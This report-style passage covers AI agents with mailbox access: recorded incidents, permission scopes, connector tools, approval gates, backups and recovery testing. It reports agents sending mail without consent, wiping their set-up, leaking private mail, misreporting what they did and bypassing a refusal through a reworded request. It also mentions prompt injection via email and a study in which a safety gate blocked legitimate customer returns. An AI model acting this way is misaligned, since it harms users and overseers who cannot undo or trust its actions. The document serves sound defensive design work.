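No mail needed restoring, but the set-up had to be reinstalled. Installing it the first time had taken considerable human help, and Shapira and colleagues don't say how long the reinstallation took. Wiping the set-up is probably R2 on Waghmare and Sufi's scale, because reinstalling it was a known further step that led to an equivalent state. A saved copy of the configuration might have made that step much shorter.

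ProtonMail's server was unaffected, although the paper sometimes says that Ash wiped its "email server", which could suggest that the mail itself was gone. A user whose agent announces that it has reset or deleted an account should therefore sign in on the provider's website before assuming the data is lost.

The opposite error is just as possible. Somebody who believed Ash's report would have left a password where the mailbox's owner could read it. Shapira and colleagues suggest that the agent could have asked the researcher to change the password, which would have made the remaining copy harmless.

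#### What reinstalling the program could not undo

The next day, the owner asked Ash to post a summary of the previous day. Ash published a long account on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents, and in doing so revealed that the secret existed. It created and removed several versions before leaving one up. Acquaintances then told the researchers that another agent had put Ash on an "arrests" list for stealing credentials. That entry later disappeared, but people outside the laboratory had already read it.

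In a separate test, Ash gave a researcher who was not its owner a file listing the senders and subjects of 124 emails, and then the full text of nine. Another agent, Jarvis, refused when asked directly for a social security number contained in an email, but disclosed it when the researcher asked for the whole message. The researchers had invented Jarvis's owner and his personal details for the test.

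Both disclosures left every email in its mailbox, so a recovery tool had nothing to restore. The owner of a real account would have had to warn the people whose mail the agent had passed on and, where bank details were involved, the bank. Such disclosures are classed as R4 on Waghmare and Sufi's scale.

This study is the best documented of the cases because the researchers could compare an agent's report with the actual state of the account. They also published the Discord conversations in full.

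### Mail sent without permission

Hindustan Times' *ChatGPT allegedly sends email to FBI without user's consent, sparking outrage online* (2026) reports a user's claim that ChatGPT emailed the FBI from a linked Gmail account. If the claim is true, the user could not remove the message from the FBI's mailbox and could only send a follow-up. Without the Sent copy or confirmation from the FBI, the claim rests on the user's word.

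Testers raised similar complaints about Instinct, a personal assistant from Spear Street Technology, during its private testing. According to OECD's *Instinct AI Assistant Sends Unauthorized Emails and Accesses User Data* (2026), another AI-generated summary, Instinct sent emails without consent, continued to access inboxes after users had revoked its access, and retained users' data. The summary doesn't specify how long the access continued. A few minutes could be the normal life of an access token, while several days would point to a more serious fault. Users can't retrieve or delete the retained data from within their mailboxes, so they have to ask the company.

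A third report, OECD's *ChatGPT Integration on Mac Sends iMessages Without User Consent* (2026), contains no specific incident to undo. Its headline refers to messages being sent, but its summary describes a flaw that allows ChatGPT to send them without approval and mentions no affected user or actual message.

The OECD monitor's labels are also a poor guide to what users can recover. It classes the Mac flaw as an incident, meaning harm has occurred, and Instinct's unauthorised emails as a hazard, meaning harm is only plausible. Someone with a mailbox to repair would consider the emails the more serious case.

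Mint describes another case at Meta, in which someone asked a technical question on an internal forum and an agent posted a flawed answer there without permission. Deleting the post would have stopped more people from reading it, but would not have reversed anything readers had already done because of it.

None of these cases is a confirmed permanent deletion of mail by an AI agent. The closest is the SolarWinds customer's complaint, but it involved a help-desk product, and the emails were probably still recoverable.

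### Which cases become public

The six cases can't show how often recovery works, because a user who moves 300 messages out of the trash in five minutes has little reason to tell anyone. Yue's case became news because she works on AI safety and had to run to her computer, and Boyd's because of the number of messages. As an invented example, suppose agents make 1,000 mistakes and users can fully reverse 950 of them. If one in 1,000 of the reversed mistakes becomes public, and one in ten of the others, the public would hear of about one reversed mistake and five that users couldn't fully reverse, even though the latter made up only 5% of the total.

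The research and the support forums each have their own biases. Shapira and colleagues invited people to break the agents, and they state that they did not try to estimate failure rates. On forums, people ask for help when a restoration has failed, and many threads end before anyone reports the outcome, as the one about the hard-deleted Exchange meeting did.

Some losses also go unreported because nobody notices them. A user who doesn't look for a trashed message before Gmail deletes it may never connect its absence with the agent. Companies that lose or restore mail have little incentive to publish the details. Unreported losses could partly offset unreported recoveries, but nobody has counted either.

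In these cases, the user had something to restore when the agent changed only their own mailbox or software, as with Ash's reset and probably Yue's inbox. If the agent had written to other people or shown them private mail, the user could at best limit the damage. This pattern follows from how the services work, so it is more reliable than any recovery rate estimated from headlines.

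## How the access path decides what can be lost

The calls an agent can make limit what it can destroy. Instructions make a bad call less likely but don't rule it out, and the agent may lose them, as Summer Yue's agent lost her order to wait for approval. Instructions can also come from someone else. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard way of offering tools to AI programs, and Google's setup guide, *Configure the Gmail MCP server*, warns that an email may contain hidden instructions that let an attacker change, steal or delete the user's data. Giving the agent no way to delete mail permanently prevents an attacker from using it to do so.

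The access path also affects what "delete" means, because an agent told to delete old mail looks for a tool that matches the instruction. If the path offers both trashing and permanent deletion, the result depends on which one the model picks.

### One instruction on six paths

Suppose a user wants to clear out old newsletters but types "delete everything older than two weeks", and the agent acts on 1 March. The table shows the worst result for a received message on each access path. An app password is a password the user generates for a single program, in this case to let it sign in over IMAP. The Exchange dates assume that single item recovery is on.

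| Access path | Worst result | Who can reverse it | Until when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail API with gmail.modify | The message is in the trash | The user, then a Workspace administrator | 31 March, then 25 April |
| Gmail API with the full scope | The message is permanently deleted | A Workspace administrator, if Google's tool covers API deletions | 26 March |
| IMAP with an app password | The server has expunged the message | Depends on the provider | 8 March at Fastmail, never at GoDaddy |
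| Microsoft Graph with Mail.ReadWrite | The message is in Purges | An Exchange administrator | 15 March by default, 31 March at most |
| Hosted connector | Depends on its tools. If they only move mail to Outlook's Deleted Items, the message is there | In that case, the user | No deadline by default |
| Browser session | The message is permanently deleted | An administrator | 26 March in Gmail, 15 March by default in Exchange |

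The choice of access path matters most for private accounts. They have no administrator, so the message is normally lost to the user at once if the agent uses the full scope, Graph or a browser session.

An agent with gmail.modify could cause slightly more loss than the table shows if it marked the old messages as spam or took "everything" to include drafts, because the administrator's recovery tool doesn't cover spam or drafts.

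An app password has no scopes, so the user can't let a program move messages without also letting it expunge them. On a Gmail account with default settings, deleting a message from the inbox over IMAP usually only archives it. But an agent that finds the "deleted" messages still in All Mail may conclude that the deletion failed, move them to the trash and expunge them there.

On Graph, the agent could also delete a whole mail folder with one call. If the user files mail by year, a folder named "2024" contains nothing from the last two weeks, so deleting it would fit the instruction.

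In a browser, the agent can use every button the user can, including "Empty Trash now", which also destroys whatever the user had trashed earlier. If the user is the organisation's administrator, the browser may also be signed in to the Admin console, which would let the agent reach the tools and settings that recovery depends on.

### Google and Microsoft divide permissions differently

Google uses separate permissions for trashing a message and permanently deleting it. Microsoft's Mail.ReadWrite permission covers both, in personal and work accounts. Microsoft does require a separate permission for sending, while Google's permission to trash messages also allows sending them.

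| Permission | Trash a message | Permanently delete a message | Send mail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gmail: gmail.modify | Yes | No | Yes |
| Gmail: full access | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Graph: Mail.ReadWrite | Yes | Yes | No |
| Graph: Mail.ReadWrite and Mail.Send | Yes | Yes | Yes |

None of these permissions suits an agent that should tidy a mailbox without destroying or sending anything. On Gmail, the scope can prevent permanent deletion of messages, but the software around the agent has to block sending. On Graph, the user can withhold permission to send, but that software has to block permanent deletion.

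Microsoft has announced that a program will need a new permission, Mail-Advanced.ReadWrite, to change sensitive parts of a message that isn't a draft, such as its subject, body or recipients. Only an administrator can approve this permission. The restriction covers altering messages, so it shouldn't be relied on to stop an agent from deleting them.

### When the limit comes from the tool

Anthropic's Microsoft 365 connector restricts deletion in a way that Graph does not. According to Anthropic's *Microsoft 365 connector security guide*, the connector has the Mail.ReadWrite permission, but its deletion tools only move mail to Deleted Items, and another tool can restore a conversation from there. The guide lists no tool for permanent deletion. An agent told to "delete everything older than two weeks" would therefore move those messages to Deleted Items, where Exchange keeps them indefinitely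 by default. The connector also limits how many changes it makes for each user, but the guide doesn't give the figure.

The limit holds because the agent never has the access token for Graph. The connector's server obtains and stores the token, and neither the user nor the Claude program can access it. An agent on the user's own computer might find a Mail.ReadWrite token in a file, bypass the tool and call permanentDelete directly. A token's scope applies to every call made with that token, whereas a tool's limit applies only to calls made through the tool.

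A company can also change what its tool does without asking users for new permission. QueryPie's *Gmail*, the documentation for a hosted connector with full access to Gmail, listed a tool named delete_email that deleted mail permanently. QueryPie later renamed it trash_email and made it move mail to the trash. This is safer, but the connector still requires full access, so QueryPie could restore permanent deletion without asking users again.

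### Three tools that reach Gmail

#### gogcli

gogcli, the tool Yue's agent used, no longer requests full access to Gmail by default. Version 0.39.0, released on 3 September, requests gmail.modify and two scopes for mail settings, according to gogcli. An agent that picked "batch delete" by mistake would now lack the extra grant the command needs, so it would get an error and the mail would stay where it was. The settings scopes still let an agent create a filter that trashes new mail as it arrives.

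The gogcli program has options that block sending, block all changes or allow only certain commands. OpenClaw's *gog* explains that the last option is easy to get wrong, because allowing "gmail" in the ordinary list also allows every command under it, including "gmail send". The exact list can allow "gmail search" alone. A general command, "api call", can reach parts of Google's API for which gogcli has no specific command, and OpenClaw says it gives broader access than a narrow list of commands.

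Most of these options are set on the command line, so they protect the user only if the agent doesn't write the command itself. An agent with shell access can leave out the option that blocks sending. A developer can instead build a copy of gogcli with the restrictions built in, or use gogcli's MCP server, which doesn't give the agent a general command line. The server is read-only unless the person who starts it allows writing.

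#### gmcli

gmcli requests only gmail.modify and has no delete command. The scope itself still allows permanent deletion of drafts and labels, but the commands documented by PyPI don't include either. They create, list and send drafts, and they create labels and add them to messages or remove them. The scope and the choice of commands together give better protection than either would alone.

By default, gmcli's trash command acts on whole conversations. If a customer wrote three weeks ago and replied yesterday, an agent clearing out old mail could trash both messages. The "--messages" option avoids this by acting on individual messages. gmcli can also send mail, so its protection covers only what is in the mailbox.

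#### A ClawHub skill with two kinds of deletion

ClawHub is a site for sharing skills, the sets of instructions that OpenClaw agents use. *Gmail Skill*, by r39132, describes one that removes messages that have a chosen label and are older than a chosen date. The skill deletes them permanently if a token with full access is stored on the computer, and otherwise moves them to the trash.

The user authorises full access once, and the token stays in a file. After that, the same request, confirmed by typing "DELETE" as before, permanently deletes messages instead of moving them to the trash. Somebody who set this up in March to clear one folder may have forgotten it by October. Deleting the token file makes the skill trash messages again, and the user should also remove the access in their Google Account.

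The skill's scheduled daily run can also shorten the time available to recover a message, because it cleans out the spam and trash folders after summarising unread mail. If the agent trashed a message on 1 March and the next morning's run permanently deleted it, the user would have had less than a day to restore it. A Workspace administrator could still restore it until 27 March.

Stopping the agent may not stop a deletion, because the skill starts deletions as separate background tasks that continue if the agent times out. r39132 documents a command for checking these tasks but not one for stopping them, so the user may have to end the process by hand or disconnect the computer.

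The skill also includes an instruction, in capital letters, that the agent must never file messages in bulk without the user's approval. But the stored token grants the same access whether or not the model follows this instruction.

### What hosted connectors can do

The table draws on Google's and Anthropic's guides, Anthropic's *Gmail*, OpenAI's *Outlook Email and Calendar apps in ChatGPT* and Microsoft's *Work IQ Mail reference (preview)*. Work IQ is a set of tools for agents that use Microsoft 365.

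| Connector | Read | Draft | Send | Trash or delete | Permanently delete mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's Gmail server | Yes | Yes | Yes | Trashes and restores | No tool listed |
| Anthropic's Gmail connector | Yes | Yes | Yes | Trashes | No tool listed |
| Anthropic's Microsoft 365 connector | Yes | Yes | Yes | Moves to Deleted Items and restores | No tool listed |
| OpenAI's Outlook app | Yes | At least as text in the chat | Yes | Moves messages, at least in shared mailboxes | No action listed |
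| Microsoft's Work IQ | Yes | Yes | Yes | Deletes, destination unclear | Unclear |

Google's server has 30 tools, and none of them deletes a message, a draft or a label. An agent can still overwrite the text of a draft. It can also create a filter but not remove it, so the user has to remove it in Gmail.

Anthropic's Gmail connector has a tool for deleting labels, but Anthropic lists none for taking a message out of the trash. The list is alphabetical and stops just before such a tool would appear, so it may be incomplete. Until a test shows otherwise, users should expect to restore trashed mail themselves.

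OpenAI's Outlook app requests the Mail.ReadWrite permission, so Microsoft Graph would let it delete mail permanently. But the actions OpenAI lists for the app include deleting contacts and contact folders, not messages. In a company workspace, an administrator turns on each action and decides whether new ones are enabled automatically. If the administrator chooses "Disable new actions", the app can't use a new action to delete mail until someone has reviewed that action.

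Microsoft's tools are the hardest to assess. The Work IQ Mail server has a "deleteMessage" tool, which probably makes the ordinary DELETE call and so sends the message to Deletions. A user can check this by having the agent delete an unimportant message.

Microsoft also has a general Work IQ server with ten tools. The *Work IQ MCP tool reference (preview)* explains that these tools act on paths that correspond to addresses in Graph. In one Microsoft example, the agent sends an email by using the do_action tool on the path for sending mail. Permanent deletion is also an action on a path, so do_action might be able to perform it unless Microsoft has blocked that path. Microsoft adds new abilities as paths and keeps the number of tools at ten, so the list of tools doesn't show what an agent can do. An administrator concerned about this can block a server for every user and agent, according to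 Microsoft's *Work IQ MCP overview (preview)*.

#### Check the connector, and check it again

Products from the same company can have different abilities. In TechRadar's *I sent an email without opening Gmail thanks to ChatGPT's new feature*, the reporter sent an email from ChatGPT, but Google's Gemini replied that it couldn't send one. Yet according to Google Cloud, the Gmail connector for Gemini Enterprise, Google's product for organisations, requests permission to send and forward mail.

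What a connector can do also changes quickly. Anthropic described its Gmail connector as read-only in April 2026 and its Microsoft 365 connector as read-only in May. Both can now send and trash mail. For organisations that already used the Microsoft connector, the new tools were off until an administrator enabled them. Anthropic says that on a private Outlook account, the tools that make changes are available as soon as the user connects it. A user who chose a connector because it could only read mail should recheck its tools every few months.

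Another connector for the same assistant may be more dangerous. Anthropic's *Airmail*, the directory page for a connector to a Mac mail program, lists "trash_messages" beside "delete_messages" and "empty_folder". An agent told to delete old mail could easily choose "delete_messages". Users can often turn off tools they don't need, which is safer than telling the agent not to use them. Engadget's *How to let Claude send emails for you* shows where to find the settings for Claude's Gmail connector.

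### A narrow scope may still allow sending

The measures described so far limit what an agent can do to stored mail. They have no effect on a message that has reached an outsider. Such a message is R4 on Waghmare and Sufi's scale, whatever scope the agent had.

A narrower scope can allow a less recoverable mistake. gogcli offers a "read-send" option as a form of least privilege, which means giving a program only the access it needs. An agent with this option can't archive a newsletter, but it can send the contents of any email to a stranger. An agent with Mail.ReadWrite but not Mail.Send has more power over a company's Exchange mailbox and could permanently delete every message, but an administrator could normally still restore them for two weeks.

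An agent that doesn't need to send mail shouldn't be able to, but other permissions can still let it do so indirectly. An agent with calendar access can trigger invitations and cancellations, and one that can create inbox rules may be able to set up forwarding.

### An agent may have a second path

An agent may have several of the paths in the six-path table, in which case its worst possible result is the worst one listed for any of them. Suppose an OpenClaw agent has a gmail.modify token, the computer still holds an app password from an old mail program, and the browser is signed in to Gmail. The token's scope doesn't allow permanent deletion, but the agent could still permanently delete mail in the browser or over IMAP with the app password.

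An agent that can't do something one way may look for another. Ash, the research agent without a tool for deleting email, reset its whole mail set-up instead. When gogcli's "batch delete" lacks the necessary grant, the program prints the exact command for requesting it, and an agent with a shell could run that command. Google still asks for consent in the browser, but an agent that controls a signed-in browser might be able to give it. None of the six cases from 2026 involved an agent widening its own mailbox access this way.

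Before relying on a narrow scope, the user should check whether the agent can also reach the account through linked apps, app passwords, stored tokens or signed-in browsers. It helps to run the agent under a separate user account on the computer, with a browser profile that isn't signed in to the mailbox. Google requires programs that use its own Gmail server to sign in through a registration marked for AI agents, and tells developers to use a separate registration for other features. The user can then remove the agent's access without cutting off those features.

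A hosted connector closes one of these routes by keeping its credentials off the user's computer. This doesn't help if the assistant can also operate a browser in which the user is signed in.

### Trashed mail still needs someone to notice

Trashed mail is recoverable only if somebody notices in time that it is missing. The instruction "delete everything older than two weeks" makes this less likely, because it removes the mail that people open least. Somebody may not need a receipt from last May until they file their next tax return.

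Suppose the user looks for an old message at random times, once every *d* days on average. The chance that they don't look during a recovery period of *t* days is e^(−t/d). The table compares Gmail's 30 days in the trash with Exchange's default 14 days in Deletions.

| Average time between searches for old mail | Chance of no search in 30 days | Chance of no search in 14 days |
|---|---|---|
| 10 days | 5% | 25% |
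| 30 days | 37% | 63% |
| 60 days | 61% | 79% |

These figures are only illustrative, and they depend on the first search revealing the mistake. It may not, because an ordinary Gmail search leaves out the trash, and somebody who finds nothing may decide that they deleted the message themselves. A quick weekly look in the trash is more reliable, because 10,000 unexpected messages are hard to miss.

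A user who opens Gmail's trash 20 days after a deletion can still restore every message. But the history of the messages' earlier labels may be gone by then, so the user may have to sort them again by hand.

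## Approval, saved copies and recovery tests

Limiting an agent's access can prevent it from permanently deleting mail, but can't bring back a message it was allowed to send. Someone has to check such actions beforehand, so approval is the first safeguard to build. The second is a saved copy of the earlier state, for mistakes that get past approval. The third is a test of whether the repair works.

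### Which actions should wait for approval

The software that makes the agent's calls has to enforce approval by holding each call until the user clicks to approve it. The hold then works even if the agent loses an instruction to wait, as Summer Yue's agent did.

Waghmare and Sufi suggest a policy for each of their classes, from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible). The agent takes R0 actions freely and notifies the user after R1 actions. It asks before R2 actions unless the user has approved a budget in advance, and always asks before R3 actions. It never takes an R4 action on its own, though a person can authorise one. The table adapts this policy to a mailbox, with an arbitrary limit of 50 messages.

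| What the agent wants to do | Approval |
|---|---|
| Search, read or write a new draft | None |
| Archive, label or trash up to 50 messages, after saving their labels | None, but the user gets a list afterwards |
| Do the same to more than 50 messages | Once for the batch |
| Send an email, or change an event that has guests | Every time |
| Create a filter, inbox rule or forwarding address | Every time |
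| Permanently delete a message or empty the trash | Blocked |

A single Gmail call can change 1,000 messages, so an approval prompt that shows only the name of the call is nearly useless. It should show how many messages the call affects, some of their subjects and where they will go.

People also stop reading prompts. According to Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), newer users of its programming agent Claude Code let it run without any manual approval in roughly 20% of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in over 40%. The experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users. Interrupting suits programming, where people can test and change the result, but it comes too late for an email that has already been sent. Anthropic advises against requiring approval for every action. For a mail agent,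 it makes sense to keep prompts rare enough that the user still reads the one shown before an email is sent.

### What tool hints leave out

Many agents get their tools through MCP, and the protocol's July 2026 specification recommends that a person always be able to refuse a tool call. Developers can attach hints to each tool to help a program decide when to ask for approval. Model Context Protocol (2026), a post on the protocol maintainers' blog, describes four of these hints.

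| Hint | What it describes | Value if the developer sets none |
|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | Whether the tool changes nothing | No |
| destructiveHint | Whether a change can remove or overwrite something, and not just add to it | Yes |
| idempotentHint | Whether repeating the same call is safe | No |
| openWorldHint | Whether the tool deals with outside people or systems | Yes |

None of the four hints shows whether an action can be reversed. Trashing a message and permanently deleting it both remove something, so a developer would probably mark both as destructive, although the user can restore a trashed message in seconds. As Waghmare and Sufi point out, the hints also leave out who can restore the earlier state, what compensation would cost and how long restoration stays possible.

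Waghmare and Sufi use a rule to convert hints into classes. A read-only tool is R0, and any other tool that deals with the outside world is R4. Of the remaining tools, destructive ones are R3 and non-destructive ones are R1. The next table applies this rule to a private mailbox, using hints that a developer might plausibly choose.

| Tool | Hints | Class from the hints | Class judged by its effect |
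|---|---|---|---|
| Search mail | Read-only | R0 | R0 |
| Archive a message | Not destructive, not open-world | R1 | R1, if there is a record |
| Trash a message | Destructive, not open-world | R3 | R1 |
| Permanently delete a message | Destructive, not open-world | R3 | R4 |
| Send an email to a customer | Open-world | R4 | R4 |

A program that relied on these hints would show the same prompt for trashing and permanent deletion. A user who had approved trashing fifty times might then approve a permanent deletion without noticing the difference.

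The result also depends on what the developer counts as outside, which could mean beyond the company's network or beyond the user's computer. If the developer treats Gmail as outside, even archiving an email becomes R4.

Many servers provide no hints, and a dishonest server can mark a tool as read-only even though it deletes files. Under the Model Context Protocol, programs should therefore not trust hints from untrusted servers, and should rely on network controls or sandboxing where they need a guarantee.

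MCPProxy's *Deep Dive* (2026) mentions another proposed hint, reversibleHint, which would show whether a tool's effects can be undone. It would distinguish moving a message to the trash from deleting it permanently. But a single yes-or-no value for a tool can't show that a message it deletes may be recoverable in a company mailbox and not in a private one.

### How much a finer scale helps

Waghmare and Sufi labelled 536 tools on 20 MCP servers. They put 333 in R0 and 115 in R4, the irreversible class, so by their labels more than half of the 203 tools outside R0 were irreversible. They could compare their labels with the developers' hints for 481 tools. The hints gave a higher class for 85 of these and a lower one for 33, so the two differed for about a quarter of the tools compared.

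Differences are more dangerous when the hints give a lower rating than the two authors did. If a program asks for approval at R2 and above, relying on the hints would let 20 tools run unchecked that the authors would stop. The developers had marked ten of those tools as read-only, while the authors rated them irreversible.

The labels are drafts that the authors produced with AI assistance. Sufi then reviewed a sample of 150 tools, rated 148 and matched the draft for 75. Sufi made 139 of the ratings by approving AI suggestions in batches. The widest disagreement was over R1, the class in which an agent may change things without asking. Sufi kept one of the 31 draft R1 labels and raised the other 30. The 118 differences therefore don't show that the hints were wrong. Anyone who uses the labels should check the ones marked "restorable" first.

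The study also estimated how often approval would interrupt people, using recorded runs of one model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, on two sets of simulated tasks. It counted the calls that different rules would have paused. In 1,209 runs without an attack, the study's own gate would have paused 1,904 calls, while a simple rule that lets an agent read freely but requires approval to write would have paused 1,895. Both come to about 1.6 prompts per run, so the gate's finer scale did not reduce interruptions.

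The gate did better against attacks. In 29 runs, an attack reached its goal through an action that could be identified. The gate would have paused at all 29 of these actions and the simple rule at 18. However, all 11 extra cases depended on treating a visit to a web page as a way for data to leak out. With such visits treated as ordinary reading, the gate would also have paused at 18.

None of this involved live mail accounts, and nobody knows whether real users would have refused the harmful calls. The read/write rule is a reasonable start for a mailbox, and one part of the gate is worth adding to it. Once the agent has read private data, any call that could send data out needs approval unless the user has already approved the destination.

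### Searching for an inverse before each call

Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, check for a way back before each call. Their system, published in October, works in four steps.

1. A person writes down in advance what reverses or compensates each tool that changes something.
2. Before such a call, POLAR looks for a sequence of those steps that fits the current state of the data.
3. It scores each step from 0 to 1. An exact inverse scores close to 1 and compensation scores less, while consuming something for good or causing an outside effect scores 0.
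4. It gives the whole sequence the score of its weakest step, and refuses the call if that is below 0.80 or if it finds no sequence.

The score of a sequence π is the lowest score among its steps u, or φ(π) = min φ(u). If an agent's plan would trash a message (score 1) and email a customer (score 0), the plan scores 0 and POLAR rejects it.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on simulated customer service for an airline, a retailer and a telecom company, attempting 150 runs for each pairing of model and company. With POLAR, the average task score rose in 8 of the 18 pairings. Four models gained between 0.11 and 0.18 on the airline tasks, but five of the six did worse on the retail tasks. The retail score of gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213. POLAR had blocked 150 of that model's attempts to process returns of delivered goods, returns that customers may have been entitled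 to request.

In a further test with one model on the airline tasks, the researchers left POLAR with no inverses to find, so it refused nearly every change. The score still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full system, so the gain may come from refusing calls, with the search for inverses adding little. The researchers also never executed the inverse sequences, and a task score doesn't measure how much harm POLAR prevented.

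A mail agent under this rule could never write to an outsider. One version of POLAR asks the user for confirmation, but Kang and colleagues report no reliable comparison for it. The written list of inverses seems the most useful part to borrow. Beside each mail tool, a developer can note which call reverses it, who can make that call and by what deadline. A tool with no entry needs approval.

Zhai and colleagues suggest changing the tools or delaying the irreversible steps. An agent that tidies an inbox and answers mail could tidy first and hold its replies for one review at the end.

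### How often agents act irreversibly

Anthropic reports that 0.8% of agent actions appeared to be irreversible, and gives sending an email to a customer as an example. It had Claude classify individual tool calls made through its public API in late 2025 and early 2026. The neighbouring table and charts are based on a random sample of 998,481 calls. If the 0.8% comes from the same sample, it represents about 8,000 calls.

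Anthropic couldn't inspect the underlying data by hand or tell real actions from tests. Nearly half the calls were for software engineering, and a long programming session counts many times because the sample is made up of calls, not tasks. An agent that answers mail probably has a much higher share, since its job is to send email.

A 0.8% share of irreversible calls is no reason to leave out approval, because the risk adds up over many calls. If each call had an independent 0.8% chance of being irreversible, an agent making 100 calls would have about a 55% chance (1 − 0.992^100) of taking at least one irreversible action. Real calls aren't independent, so this is only a rough guide.

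### What to save before a bulk change

Users also approve actions they shouldn't, and a saved record of the earlier state makes it possible to repair many of those mistakes. The record's contents should depend on what the agent could destroy.

| Planned change | What to save first |
|---|---|
| Archive, label or trash in Gmail | Each message's ID and labels |
| Move mail in Outlook | Each message's ID and folder, then the new ID after the move |
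| Move mail over IMAP | The folder, UID, flags and Message-ID header |
| Delete a label | Its name and the IDs of all messages that carry it |
| Overwrite a draft | The full text and attachments |
| Change or delete an event | All its fields, including the recurrence rule, joining details and guests' responses |
| Any change where permanent deletion is possible | A complete copy of each message, with headers and attachments |

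Gmail's own history of label changes may expire too soon to replace this record.

Saving copies of messages can take much longer than the action that the copies guard against, because Gmail's quota allows a program to archive messages in bulk far faster than it can fetch them one by one. If only labels are at risk, the program can avoid most of this delay by listing the message IDs under each label instead.

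The program should save a fixed list of messages and then change exactly those. If it saves the results of a search and the agent repeats the search a minute later to make the changes, the record won't include any mail that arrived in between.

Waghmare and Sufi add the useful rule that the software must confirm the copy exists before the call goes ahead and, if saving fails, treat the action as having no copy. In their file tests, the system withheld the edit every time the copy was unavailable. But saved copies removed only one prompt in the 1,209 runs without an attack.

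#### Where to keep the copies

The copies should be stored where the agent can't change or delete them. A separate program can write them to storage under another user account that the agent can't open. The agent could change or delete copies kept in the same mailbox, or in an ordinary folder on a computer where it has a command line.

A complete copy of a mailbox gives attackers a second place to steal mail from. It includes messages other people wrote and keeps messages that the user later deletes on purpose. Lists of IDs and labels reveal much less, although a label such as "Divorce" still reveals something. It is therefore better to save full copies only of messages whose text is at risk, encrypt them and delete them after a fixed period. Thirty days would match how long Gmail keeps messages in the trash, but a user who rarely looks for old mail may want longer. An organisation should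 apply the same access and retention rules to the copies as to the original mail.

### Restoring without erasing later work

Waghmare and Sufi compared three ways of undoing an agent's edit to a file, one of which was writing back a whole saved copy. They used four versions of a text file, and the results were the same for all four.

| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the whole saved copy | Restore only if nothing has changed since | Merge the versions |
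|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Restores the file | Restores the file | Restores the file |
| Someone edited another paragraph | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file for a person | Removes only the agent's edit |
| Someone edited the same line | Erases the later edit | Leaves the file for a person | Leaves the file for a person |

Restoring saved labels can also undo sorting the user has done since. Suppose an agent archives 1,000 inbox messages on Monday. By Wednesday, the user has filed 60 of them under "Tax" and trashed 15. Restoring the labels saved before the archiving would return all 1,000 to the inbox, remove "Tax" from the 60 and take the 15 out of the trash.

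A merge would keep the "Tax" labels but still put those 60 messages back in the inbox, even if the user had finished with them. It is safer to restore only the messages whose labels have not changed since the agent acted. To do this, the program needs a second record of each message's labels as the agent left them. In this example, it restores the 925 messages whose current labels match that record and gives the user a list of the other 75. The comparison should ignore the UNREAD label so that opening a message doesn't add it to the list.

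Waghmare and Sufi didn't test what happens if someone changes the mailbox during the restoration. The user should leave the mailbox alone until the restoration finishes, and the program should check each message's labels again just before changing them.

### A recovery test with 100 messages

An undo command that works in ordinary cases can fail in special ones. Waghmare and Sufi tested the documented way to undo a saved change in Git, a program that tracks versions of files. It restored everything they measured after an ordinary change, but when the user had been partway through combining two versions, it lost the information about that unfinished merge. Mailboxes have special cases too, and testing in a trial account is a safe way to find them.

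The following plan for a Gmail account is a suggestion that no published study has tested. Each message has a number in its subject line, and the test includes one mistake of each kind.

| Messages | Mistake | Correct result after the repair |
|---|---|---|
| 30, of which 10 were already archived | Archive all 30 | 20 in the inbox, 10 still archived |
| 20 | Trash | Back where they were |
| 10 | Mark as spam | Back where they were |
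| 10 | Remove a label | The label is back on all 10 |
| 10 | Permanently delete | Gmail refused the call, or saved copies restored the text, date and attachments |
| 20 | None | Unchanged |

The test should also include an overwritten draft, an unwanted filter, an email to a second trial account and a cancelled meeting with that account as a guest.

1. Create the trial account in the same service and organisation as the real one, with the same settings and the same access for the agent. A private account can't show what an administrator could restore.
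2. Send the 100 messages to it, label them and save a list of the correct final labels where the person doing the repair won't see it.
3. Make the mistakes with a script that uses the agent's own access. Asking the agent to make them would mostly test whether it obeys.
4. Change five of the affected messages by hand, as a user would, and update the list of correct labels.
5. Give the agent's log and the saved records to the person who would handle a real repair, and start the clock.
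6. When that person reports that the repair is complete, stop the clock and compare every message with the list.

The count should show how many messages are in the mailbox and, separately, how many have the right labels. If a repair returns all 100 messages to the mailbox but puts the 10 previously archived ones in the inbox and overwrites two of the five later changes, only 88 messages have the right labels.

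#### What counts as a pass

Before the test, the organisation should write down what it expects to recover and how quickly, for example within an hour. The repair passes if it restores every recoverable message with exactly the right labels, preserves all five later changes, leaves no duplicates and finishes within the time limit. If it restores only 99 of 100 recoverable messages, it fails until someone can explain the missing one, because the same fault could affect thousands of similar messages.

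The email test passes if the software held the email for approval. If the email went out, the repair can't recall it, so the test should check whether the person found the right recipient and sent a correction. The meeting test passes only if both the organiser's and the guest's calendars are correct.

An administrator's restoration can take days, so the test should time it separately. In a Workspace account whose agent has full access, trying to restore the ten deleted messages would also show whether the administrator's tool can recover mail deleted through the API.

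#### Why a large mailbox may still fail

A perfect result on 100 test messages is weak evidence that a repair will work on the real mailbox. A repair that fails for 3% of messages, or 1,500 in a mailbox of 50,000, would still have about a 5% chance (0.97^100) of restoring every message in a random sample of 100. The test messages are less representative than a random sample because the tester invented them, and they lack the oddities of fifteen years of real mail. Running the same test ten times doesn't help much. Waghmare and Sufi say of their own repeated trials that repetition shows that a result is repeatable, not that it holds for other cases.

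Some faults appear only with large numbers of messages. A hundred messages fit on one page of Gmail's search results and in one batch call, so a script that doesn't request a second page would still pass a test of that size. A second run with 1,500 messages would exceed the 500-message page limit, the 1,000-message batch limit and, if the script restores messages one at a time, the per-minute quota. It would still be far below the 20 GB at which Exchange starts to remove deleted items early.

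A test finished in one afternoon also can't show how delay affects recovery. The tester can leave a few of the mistakes in place and repair them ten days later, when Gmail's history may have expired, leaving only the saved records. The tester needs to repeat the whole test when the agent's access or tools change.
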